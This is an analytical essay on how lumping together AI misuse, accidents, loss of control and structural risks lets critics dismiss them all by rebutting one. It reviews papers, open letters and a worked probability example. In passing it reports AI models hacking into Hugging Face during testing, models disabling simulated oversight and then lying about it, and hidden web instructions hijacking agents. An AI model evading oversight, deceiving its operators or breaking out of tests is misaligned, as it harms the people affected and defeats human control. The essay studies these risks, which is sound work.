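# How conflating distinct AI risk scenarios lets decision-makers dismiss all of them together

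## The AI risks that get merged and the argument that dismisses them

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) describe several different dangers. A criminal might use a chatbot to plan an attack, or a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian. A powerful system might escape the control of the people who run it. Cheap automated work might disrupt a country's labour market even if nobody acted wrongly and no machine malfunctioned. Each of these is a risk scenario, a specific account of who or what acts, by what steps, and what harm results.

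Politicians, journalists and researchers often discuss different AI risks under a single heading such as "AI risk" or "AI safety". This allows someone to show that one scenario is far-fetched, usually the one in which a superintelligent machine wipes out humanity, and conclude that AI risk needs no action. This is wholesale dismissal, because the conclusion also covers risks the speaker has not examined, such as fraud, cyberattacks and faulty medical advice. To see where this argument can go wrong, readers need to know something about what each scenario assumes.

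### Four kinds of scenario

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 case in which a research team took an AI system built to design medicines and showed that people could easily repurpose it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Someone who wanted such weapons could use the system this way without any malfunction in the software.

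An AI accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or that people wrongly rely on. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its brittle vision software, which would make the crash a clear example.

In a loss of control scenario, AI systems pursue goals their operators did not want, and nobody can correct or stop them. The closest thing to a real example happened in July 2026, when advanced models that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

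Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, jobs, power or institutions, with no single culprit or failure. For example, nuclear deterrence rests on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines much easier to track, a government with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if no AI system failed or took part in the fighting.

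In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used the nuclear case to argue for dividing risks into accidents, misuse and structure, at a time when people usually spoke only of the first two. They argued that "accidents" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the machine that misbehaved, and so to remedies for that step alone. They drew a parallel with the European railway system before 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, its interlocking schedules pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped bring on the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended.

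Their scheme has no separate category for loss of control. It counts any unintended behavior as an accident risk, whether a system misreads a road or resists shutdown. But loss of control is different enough to justify a fourth category, because a system that resists shutdown must have something like a goal and the skill to protect it, while a fault alone can make a car crash.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which they discuss separately. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. The 2026 edition omits bias, privacy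 and copyright, which the 2025 edition discussed, because it covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include much of what Bengio and colleagues classify as malicious use.

| Kind of scenario | What the AI must be able to do | What people must intend | Goals of the system's own | Evidence by late 2026 |
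|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with a harmful task; a narrow tool can be enough | Harm | None | Bengio and colleagues document scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, with little data on how common they are. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons |
| Accident | Very little, as long as someone relies on it | No harm, though often carelessness | None | Fabricated information, flawed code, misleading advice, fatal car crashes |
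| Loss of control | Plan over long periods, evade oversight, resist shutdown | No harm, though someone could order it | Goals that conflict with the operators' | Laboratory demonstrations up to 2025, then the attack on Hugging Face |
| Structural risk | Enough for wide adoption | No harm; ordinary competition will do | None | Weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed jobs, without an effect on total employment in early data; the nuclear case remains hypothetical |

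Loss of control requires more than the other scenarios. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. They judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that no existing system had the capabilities. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratories and then made false statements about it, but they failed at long tasks. The Hugging Face attack seven months later makes that judgement look dated, at least for the ability to break out of a test and do damage. A critic who could refute any one of the three conditions would have answered the loss-of-control scenario, but not the blackmail scenario, which needs only a blackmailer and a competent text generator.

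### Where the categories blur

A real event can fit more than one row of the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the Hugging Face attack as a "significant security incident". *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release from Alabama's Attorney General, called the same event a "data breach" and blamed the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint, filed in November, refers to "loss-of-control incidents" and alleges that OpenAI officials told investigators of more than 80 during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson used the term "misaligned model activity" and described it as a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The label affects the remedy, because people who hear of a data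 breach think of passwords and fines, while people who hear of lost control may ask whether the company should be running such tests at all.

Whether the attack counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI later notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and published a technical report, which suggests that it regained control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions and finds no common one. The European Commission's code of practice, for example, allows for a loss that operators can reverse, while several scientific statements do not. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened, because only one of them counts the July 2026 attack.

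Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations of the Uber crash found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed these pressures.

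Carelessness of this sort doesn't fit neatly under either accident or misuse. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed disasters caused by negligence between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that calling something an "accident" doesn't have to excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

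Some cases begin as one kind of harm and turn into another. Suppose an attacker sends an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to break into one company's network. If the agent goes on to attack targets the attacker never chose and stops responding to commands, misuse has become loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also consider a more direct route, in which someone deliberately directs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. Hidden instructions on a website can also hijack someone else's agent, so that the attack looks like a malfunction to the agent's owner.

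Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect most real cases to be mixtures. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Their own scheme differs again, separating misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic risk, and treating accidents as something that makes the others worse. The distinctions are still useful because they let us ask skeptics which part of a scenario they doubt. The story of the runaway agent, for example, needs both a willing attacker at the start and an uncontrollable system at the end.

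### Loose terms among critics and warners

Swoboda and colleagues criticize both sides of the debate over AI and extinction for "terminological ambiguity, conflation of distinct risk scenarios, and vague claims". Among the critics, they name Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere. Around the 2023 summit, Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible". In *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for work on bias in face recognition, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without distinguishing these forms of harm.

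People who warn about AI risks are no clearer about their terms. In a 2023 article Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues find no definition of existential risk in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which focuses on AI disempowering humanity and on the extinction that would follow. A 2023 overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them.

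Most of these examples concern how bad an outcome is, and only Buolamwini's clearly concerns how it comes about. A writer can use "catastrophic" loosely and still distinguish bioweapons from rogue machines, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, so the evidence for muddled language is better than the evidence for muddled scenarios. But muddled language also does damage. An existential risk is usually a risk of human extinction or of permanent collapse or disempowerment, while Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. A listener who treats "existential" and "catastrophic" as synonyms will not notice that a proof that AI won't cause human extinction doesn't rule out a pandemic that affects 800 million people.

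Swoboda and colleagues themselves merge distinct risks. They describe two pathways to extinction, one through misaligned AI and one through "accidents and misuse". The second groups terrorists with careless engineers, which suits their purpose because neither case requires superintelligence. But the grouping would be unhelpful to a legislator, because a law that deters terrorists may do nothing to prevent engineers' accidents.

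Bundling means presenting several scenarios under one name, warning or law, in a way that leads people to accept or reject them as one. It isn't necessarily dishonest, and it is hard to avoid in a short public statement.

### The argument in four steps

Imagine a minister who must decide on a rule that obliges AI companies to test whether their models help users to make dangerous pathogens. Wholesale dismissal would run like this:

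1. The minister picks one scenario from the many in circulation, the superintelligent machine that kills everyone.
2. The minister rebuts it by saying that people would notice and turn the computers off. Eric Schmidt, then at the head of Google's parent company, made that reply in 2016.
3. The minister announces a conclusion about "AI risk" or "safety" in general: the fears are overblown.
4. The minister drops the rule on pathogen testing.

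Swoboda and colleagues think the off-switch reply fails, because a superintelligence would foresee the attempt and could keep copies of itself elsewhere. Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't address the danger behind the pathogen rule, because a person who wants to make a pathogen doesn't want to turn the computer off. To justify dropping the rule because of this reply, the minister needs a further premise, that either both dangers are real or neither is, and has not argued for it. Such a premise is sometimes true, since scenarios can share an assumption, but then somebody has to identify the assumption.

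A narrow rejection dismisses one risk scenario and judges the others on their own evidence. In a 2023 magazine essay that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips and would therefore want to preserve them. They also granted that such a system could cause mass casualties if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and called for every effort to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of that kind. A narrow rejection can still be wrong. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might find ways to acquire resources without human help.

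A motive attack rejects a warning because of what the warner stands to gain, without addressing its content. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has come close to this in calling the extinction narrative a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Her charge overlaps with the claim that such warnings distract from present harms. The same attack could be made against Swoboda and colleagues, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is a good reason to check their quotations, but it does not show that Gomez or Bengio used words carefully.

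### Three tests for a real case

Speeches and vetoes rarely set out their reasoning step by step, so a claim that someone dismissed all AI risks together needs to be checked against the record. The first thing to establish is which scenario the speaker rebutted. Mocking "doomers" doesn't rebut any scenario, and attacking the finances of people who warn about AI risks should be classified as a motive attack.

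The next step is to check whether the rebuttal supports the conclusion. "Superintelligence is decades away", if true, supports "we need no superintelligence law this year", but not "AI safety is a scare story". Critics deserve some leeway when the people warning about AI combined the risks themselves, because the critics at least answered what was said.

The last and hardest step is to establish whether the conclusion affected a measure against another hazard. Officials drop rules because of cost, lobbying or doubts about jurisdiction, so a dismissive remark about doomsayers in the same week proves little. Stronger evidence would be a minister citing the extinction debate as the reason for withdrawing a rule on cyberattacks. If no measure was affected, the speaker may have reasoned badly, but little was at stake.

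*The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards and colleagues, rebuts only one scenario, in which a superintelligence turns on humanity. The title is too broad, because an engineered pandemic might also threaten human survival, and a machine's need for chips has no bearing on that risk. But the essay calls for action on autonomous weapons and does not propose giving up protection against any other risk.

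## When disproving one scenario weakens the case for the others

Someone who warns that AI could do serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of control is right if any one of those scenarios is possible, so disproving one doesn't refute the warning. If we knew that one of the three had to happen, ruling one out would make the other two more likely, as when a detective clears one of three suspects. Nobody knows that about AI, and ordinarily, rebutting the loss-of-control scenario leaves misuse and accidents exactly as likely as they were.

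Disproving one scenario weakens the case for the others when it disproves a premise they share. For example, a village might fear both a flood and a landslide because heavy rain is forecast. A corrected forecast of dry weather would remove the reason for both fears, but a new flood wall would protect only against the flood. For AI, the most obvious shared premise is that systems will soon become far more capable. A system would need great skill to escape competent operators, and more skill would also make it more useful to criminals. Accidents depend much less on this premise, because people can rely too heavily on a weak system.

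### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real risks. C is the claim that AI becomes far more capable soon, and it has a probability of 50%. If C is true, loss of control has a probability of 20%, misuse 16% and accident 5%. If C is false, the probabilities are 0%, 4% and 5%. The three harms are independent given C, so once we know whether C is true, learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the others.

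To find the chance of at least one harm, work out the chance of none and subtract it from 1:

- If C is true, the chance of no harm is 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.638, so the chance of at least one is 36.2%.
- If C is false, the chance of no harm is 1 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, so the chance of at least one is 8.8%.
- Since C is as likely as not, the overall chance is halfway between the two, or 22.5%.

If a critic shows that even very capable systems would stay controllable, but nobody changes their mind about C, the 0.80 in the first line becomes 1. The chance of at least one harm if C is true then falls to 1 − (0.84 × 0.95) = 20.2%. The chance if C is false is still 8.8%, so the overall chance is halfway between the two, at 14.5%. If a critic instead shows that C is false, only the second line applies, and the overall chance is 8.8%.

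| | Before any rebuttal | Capable systems stay controllable | C is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Accident | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one | 22.5% | 14.5% | 8.8% |

Both critics' arguments rule out loss of control, but only the second's also lowers the estimated probability of misuse. Which scenarios a rebuttal weakens depends on the premise it attacks. Even the second critic's argument doesn't justify dismissing every scenario, because more than a third of the original risk remains.

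Real rebuttals are often less clear-cut. Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells us that loss of control won't happen but doesn't say why. One possible reason is that AI never becomes capable enough, so our probability for C should drop from 50% to 44%, and the total falls to 13.9% instead of 14.5%. A critic may also weaken C without disproving it. Cutting its probability from 50% to 25% lowers the total to 15.6%, nearly as much as eliminating loss of control does. So a good argument that AI progress will be slow should somewhat lower our estimates of several risks, even if it is far from conclusive.

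Distrusting a forecaster's other warnings because one prediction failed is different, since it is a judgement about the forecaster and doesn't require the predictions to share a premise.

### Which premises experts dispute

Critics seldom say which premise they are attacking. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out by having several language models break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models split each argument into premises and labelled each one as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed premises that the speakers had left unstated, which the models supplied.

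The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The researchers counted the "root" disagreements in these pairs, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be bad and disagreed about how AI would develop and behave.

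The optimists in the worked example used versions of both rebuttals. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because it is a product of engineering rather than evolution. The second argument does not address C. The first does not rule C out, though it may sound as if it does. AI could become far more capable, and far more useful to criminals, without becoming superintelligent.

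One of the optimists was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In Koçak and colleagues' summary, he concluded that catastrophic risks, including rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion, are overstated and manageable. He had some grounds for treating these risks together, because some of his premises apply to all three. He argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Another premise, that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages like a spam filter, applies only to persuasion.

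In a separate interview, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that people can recover from a cyberattack and fix the flaw, but extinction allows no second chance. This challenges the premise about countermeasures, and it is a serious objection in the case of loss of control. It is weaker for a bioweapon that kills thousands of people, because governments could still tighten their defences afterwards. The premise can therefore be sound for some risks and not others.

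The podcast debate about jobs came from different underlying disagreements. Nearly half were about forecasts, mainly whether new work would replace the work AI eliminates, as it did after earlier inventions. Proof that AI will stay under human control would not settle that question. These results come from one podcast's guests. Language models did most of the sorting, though two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers.

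### Rejecting superintelligence without rejecting the rest

In their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. But they accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely.

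They dispute the step from capability to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, an AI system gains power when organisations deploy it and give it access to things that matter. They think organisations do this gradually, after the system has proved reliable in less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from the same idea.

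This resembles the first rebuttal in the worked example, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply it to everything else. They think that companies usually have good reasons to prevent accidents and that regulation should cover the cases where they don't. They treat arms races, in which competitors deploy AI without enough oversight, as an old problem that regulators have handled in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation. They explicitly exclude military AI, which could be different.

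They make a different argument about misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training models to refuse bad requests will never be enough. They want the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers, or checks on people who buy materials for biological weapons.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. The paper says structural risks such as inequality and mass surveillance become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology.

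In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their reasoning about jobs doesn't extend to misuse. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations will adopt it slowly, but an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to change how they work. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, likewise noted that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. An official who cited "normal technology" as a reason to abandon a deepfake law would be misusing their argument.

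Their own position relies on a shared premise, that the defences that protect people against misuse, such as better cybersecurity, will also protect them against misaligned AI. If governments fail to build those defences, both risks grow. The reply to Thompson concedes that governments' record on this has been "underwhelming", so part of the reassurance about loss of control depends on investment that governments have yet to make.

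Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, attacks a different premise, the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can match people at most mental tasks. In *The Myth of AGI*, he finds three connected fallacies in the catastrophe scenarios built on this idea. A later article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is subtitled "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

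The claim that AGI is an illusion could mean that the concept is confused and there is no single quality of general intelligence for machines to attain. Or it could mean that machines won't become much more capable than they are. Only the second meaning counts against the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. If the concept is merely confused, a system might still be superb at finding flaws in software, and so useful to hackers, while being poor at almost everything else. A rebuttal of AGI can therefore justify dropping a policy that makes sense only if AGI is coming, but not a policy on cyberattacks, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

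### What the capability results of 2026 change

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

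This is strong evidence for C. Treating C as certain in the worked example raises the chance of at least one harm from 22.5% to 36.2%. If the critic shows that capable systems stay controllable, the remaining chance of harm is now 20.2% instead of 14.5%, because misuse has become more likely.

The proof seriously undermines any dismissal of AI risks that assumed AI was about to stall. It counts heavily against Mueller's "illusion" if the word means that machines won't become much more capable. But it hardly matters if Mueller's point is that general intelligence is a confused idea, since a machine could be brilliant at mathematics without being general.

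Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted C all along. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come to favor their thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. Ten days before the Riemann announcement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also saw a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for one of their tests. A proof in Lean is about as checkable as a task can be, so it fits this pattern.

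Some developments would count against them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI improving itself by automating AI research. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof points that way. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including making better AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that the effects of AI will stay gradual.

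Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that powerful AI is coming sooner but denies that this should make people more pessimistic about survival. Snider argues that it is fortunate for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world. In the worked example, this can be represented by making C certain and halving the chance of loss of control given C to 10%. The overall chance of loss of control is then 10%, as it was at the start, but the total rises to 28.2% because the chance of misuse has risen from 10% to 16%. Even if Snider is right about extinction, the case for action against misuse would be stronger than before.

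The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and much less from development. OpenAI was still testing the models involved and no customer had adopted them, so the slow and cautious process by which organisations come to trust a new system had no chance to stop them. But the attack isn't evidence that people would be unable to contain the danger, and OpenAI's response afterwards was roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of a company whose system behaves badly.

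### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument, made easy to refute. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified a second form, now known as the weak man, in which the critic answers the opponent's weakest real argument and ignores the better ones. Later work added the hollow man, an argument that no opponent has made.

A weak man argument is hard to spot because every quotation may be accurate. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) places part of the fault in the critic's attempt to end the discussion after answering the chosen argument. A minister who rebuts the rogue superintelligence scenario and then drops a rule on pathogen testing makes this mistake. Some people do believe in that scenario, so it isn't a straw man, but it was never the reason for the rule.

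Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, define straw man fallacies in terms of *inappropriately* constructing or selecting weak versions of the other side's arguments. So if a campaign group puts extinction at the top of its open letter, a critic who answers that claim first has made a fair choice.

Dismissing all the scenarios together can also be a mistake when the critic has refuted the best-supported one rather than a weak one. Refuting the strongest of five arguments for a single conclusion weakens the case for that conclusion a lot. But misuse, accidents and loss of control are separate dangers, so even a perfect reply to one doesn't weaken the case for the others, except where they share the refuted premise.

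### Rejecting a policy on cost

A policy against a real risk can still be a bad idea. The starting figures were 10% for misuse and 5% for accidents, and for simplicity we can treat both harms as equally bad. One measure would halve the accident risk, and another that costs the same would cut the misuse risk by a tenth. The first removes 2.5 percentage points of risk and the second removes 1, so the money should go to accidents first, even though misuse is twice as likely.

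Narayanan and Kapoor would not want governments to make real decisions this way. They argue that nobody has the record of similar past events or the precise model needed to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI poses risks of misuse but still oppose strict controls on who may have powerful models. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive, but they could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments would have to keep tightening the rules to keep them effective,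 and law-abiding companies and users would bear much of the burden. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Someone who believes the gap between open and closed models is longer, or that a few months' delay is very valuable, could accept all of this reasoning and still favour controls. That disagreement is about what a policy costs and achieves, and both sides can still agree that the danger is real. The minister could reject the pathogen-testing rule on the same grounds, by showing that it would cost too much or that screening orders for synthetic DNA would protect more people, but the remark that people could always turn the computers off supports neither claim.

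## Why warnings about different AI risks arrive as one package

An official who treats all AI risks as one risk may be following the people who warned about them. The two best-known public warnings of 2023 came from organisations that wanted governments to act, and neither made clear which scenario readers should judge.

### Two warnings from 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, called on every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It asked in consecutive questions whether we should let machines spread propaganda, whether we should automate every job, whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. Propaganda is usually a misuse risk, because somebody wants it spread. Job loss is a structural risk, and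 the last two are loss-of-control risks or close to it.

A pause in training suits the last two questions far better than the first two. Chatbots already on sale could write propaganda, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop people using them. The letter also proposes remedies that fit the first two questions, such as watermarks for AI-generated material and institutions to cope with economic disruption. But the institute never matched each remedy to its danger, so a reader who thinks nonhuman minds are science fiction may reject watermarks too.

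The institute also grouped together evidence about different risks. To support the single claim that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", it cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a study of AI's possible effects on jobs, and a paper on language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, who considers the extinction narrative a diversion.

The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page reports 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the chief executive of Getty Images, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence. The list doesn't show which of the four questions persuaded each person to sign.

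Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Extinction through an engineered virus would be misuse, extinction through a rogue superintelligence would be loss of control, and a nuclear war that AI made more likely could be a structural risk. A critic has to guess which of these the signatories meant, and may well pick the one that is easiest to mock.

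In a short preamble, the center acknowledged that people were discussing a "broad spectrum" of AI risks, but said it could be hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. It said it had kept the statement brief to make this easier and to show experts how many of their colleagues were worried.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, supplied some of the detail missing from the one-sentence statement. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called malicious use and misinformation "immediate" risks and treated the threat to human existence from future systems as a further problem. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that he also told CBS of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", including AI-designed bioweapons. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale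 with nuclear war", although the signatories had said only that both deserved priority.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute listed the harms only in an introductory paragraph, separate from the sentence people signed. They range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and extinction.

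More than 71,000 people have signed a call to ban AI superintelligence. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of the signatories' reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the chance of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio wanted systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies".

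A ban on superintelligence would do little about Gordon-Levitt's complaint, because an ordinary chatbot can manipulate a child. But he and Russell could sign the same sentence because signing didn't require them to agree on a reason. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it is a normal way to build a coalition. It causes difficulty later, when a critic asks what the 71,000 people are afraid of and there is no single answer.

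Broad coalitions can agree on more detail than this. In March 2026, Bannon, Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with teachers' and actors' unions. It contains 33 principles, including off-switches for powerful systems, data rights, and tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. The detail made full agreement harder. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support" of the general vision but added that some provisions, on liability and competition, would need more work. Signatories still endorse the whole list, but because the principles are separate, a critic can reject one without rejecting the others.

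| Text | Harms in the signed text | Main demand | What is left if superintelligence is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Six-month pause in training | The case against propaganda and for watermarks, audits and liability, and much of the worry about jobs |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Make it a global priority | Extinction through misuse or war, which the signatories did not spell out |
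| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None | Ban until conditions are met | Nothing in the demand, though some harms in the introduction |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Many, including addiction, monopoly and loss of privacy | 33 principles | Nearly all of it |

### One name for a field, a policy and a movement

"AI safety" can refer to a research field, a set of policies, or a movement with close ties to effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and often give great weight to the distant future. Governments have also put the phrase in the names of new institutes, some of which they later renamed. A politician who calls AI safety a scare story could be talking about any of these.

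In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out what AI safety researchers work on. They searched two large databases in November 2023 for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. From the resulting 2,783 candidates, they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

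They sorted the rest into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers (mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes). The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions. Other papers dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, or with robots and software agents that act dangerously while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included theoretical work on agents that resist correction and some papers on extinction and the containment of superintelligence.

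Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions of extinction. That resistance is what wholesale dismissal looks like to the people giving the warnings. If a minister decides that superintelligence is a fantasy and cuts funding for "AI safety", the cut could fall on research into why a medical classifier fails on blurred scans.

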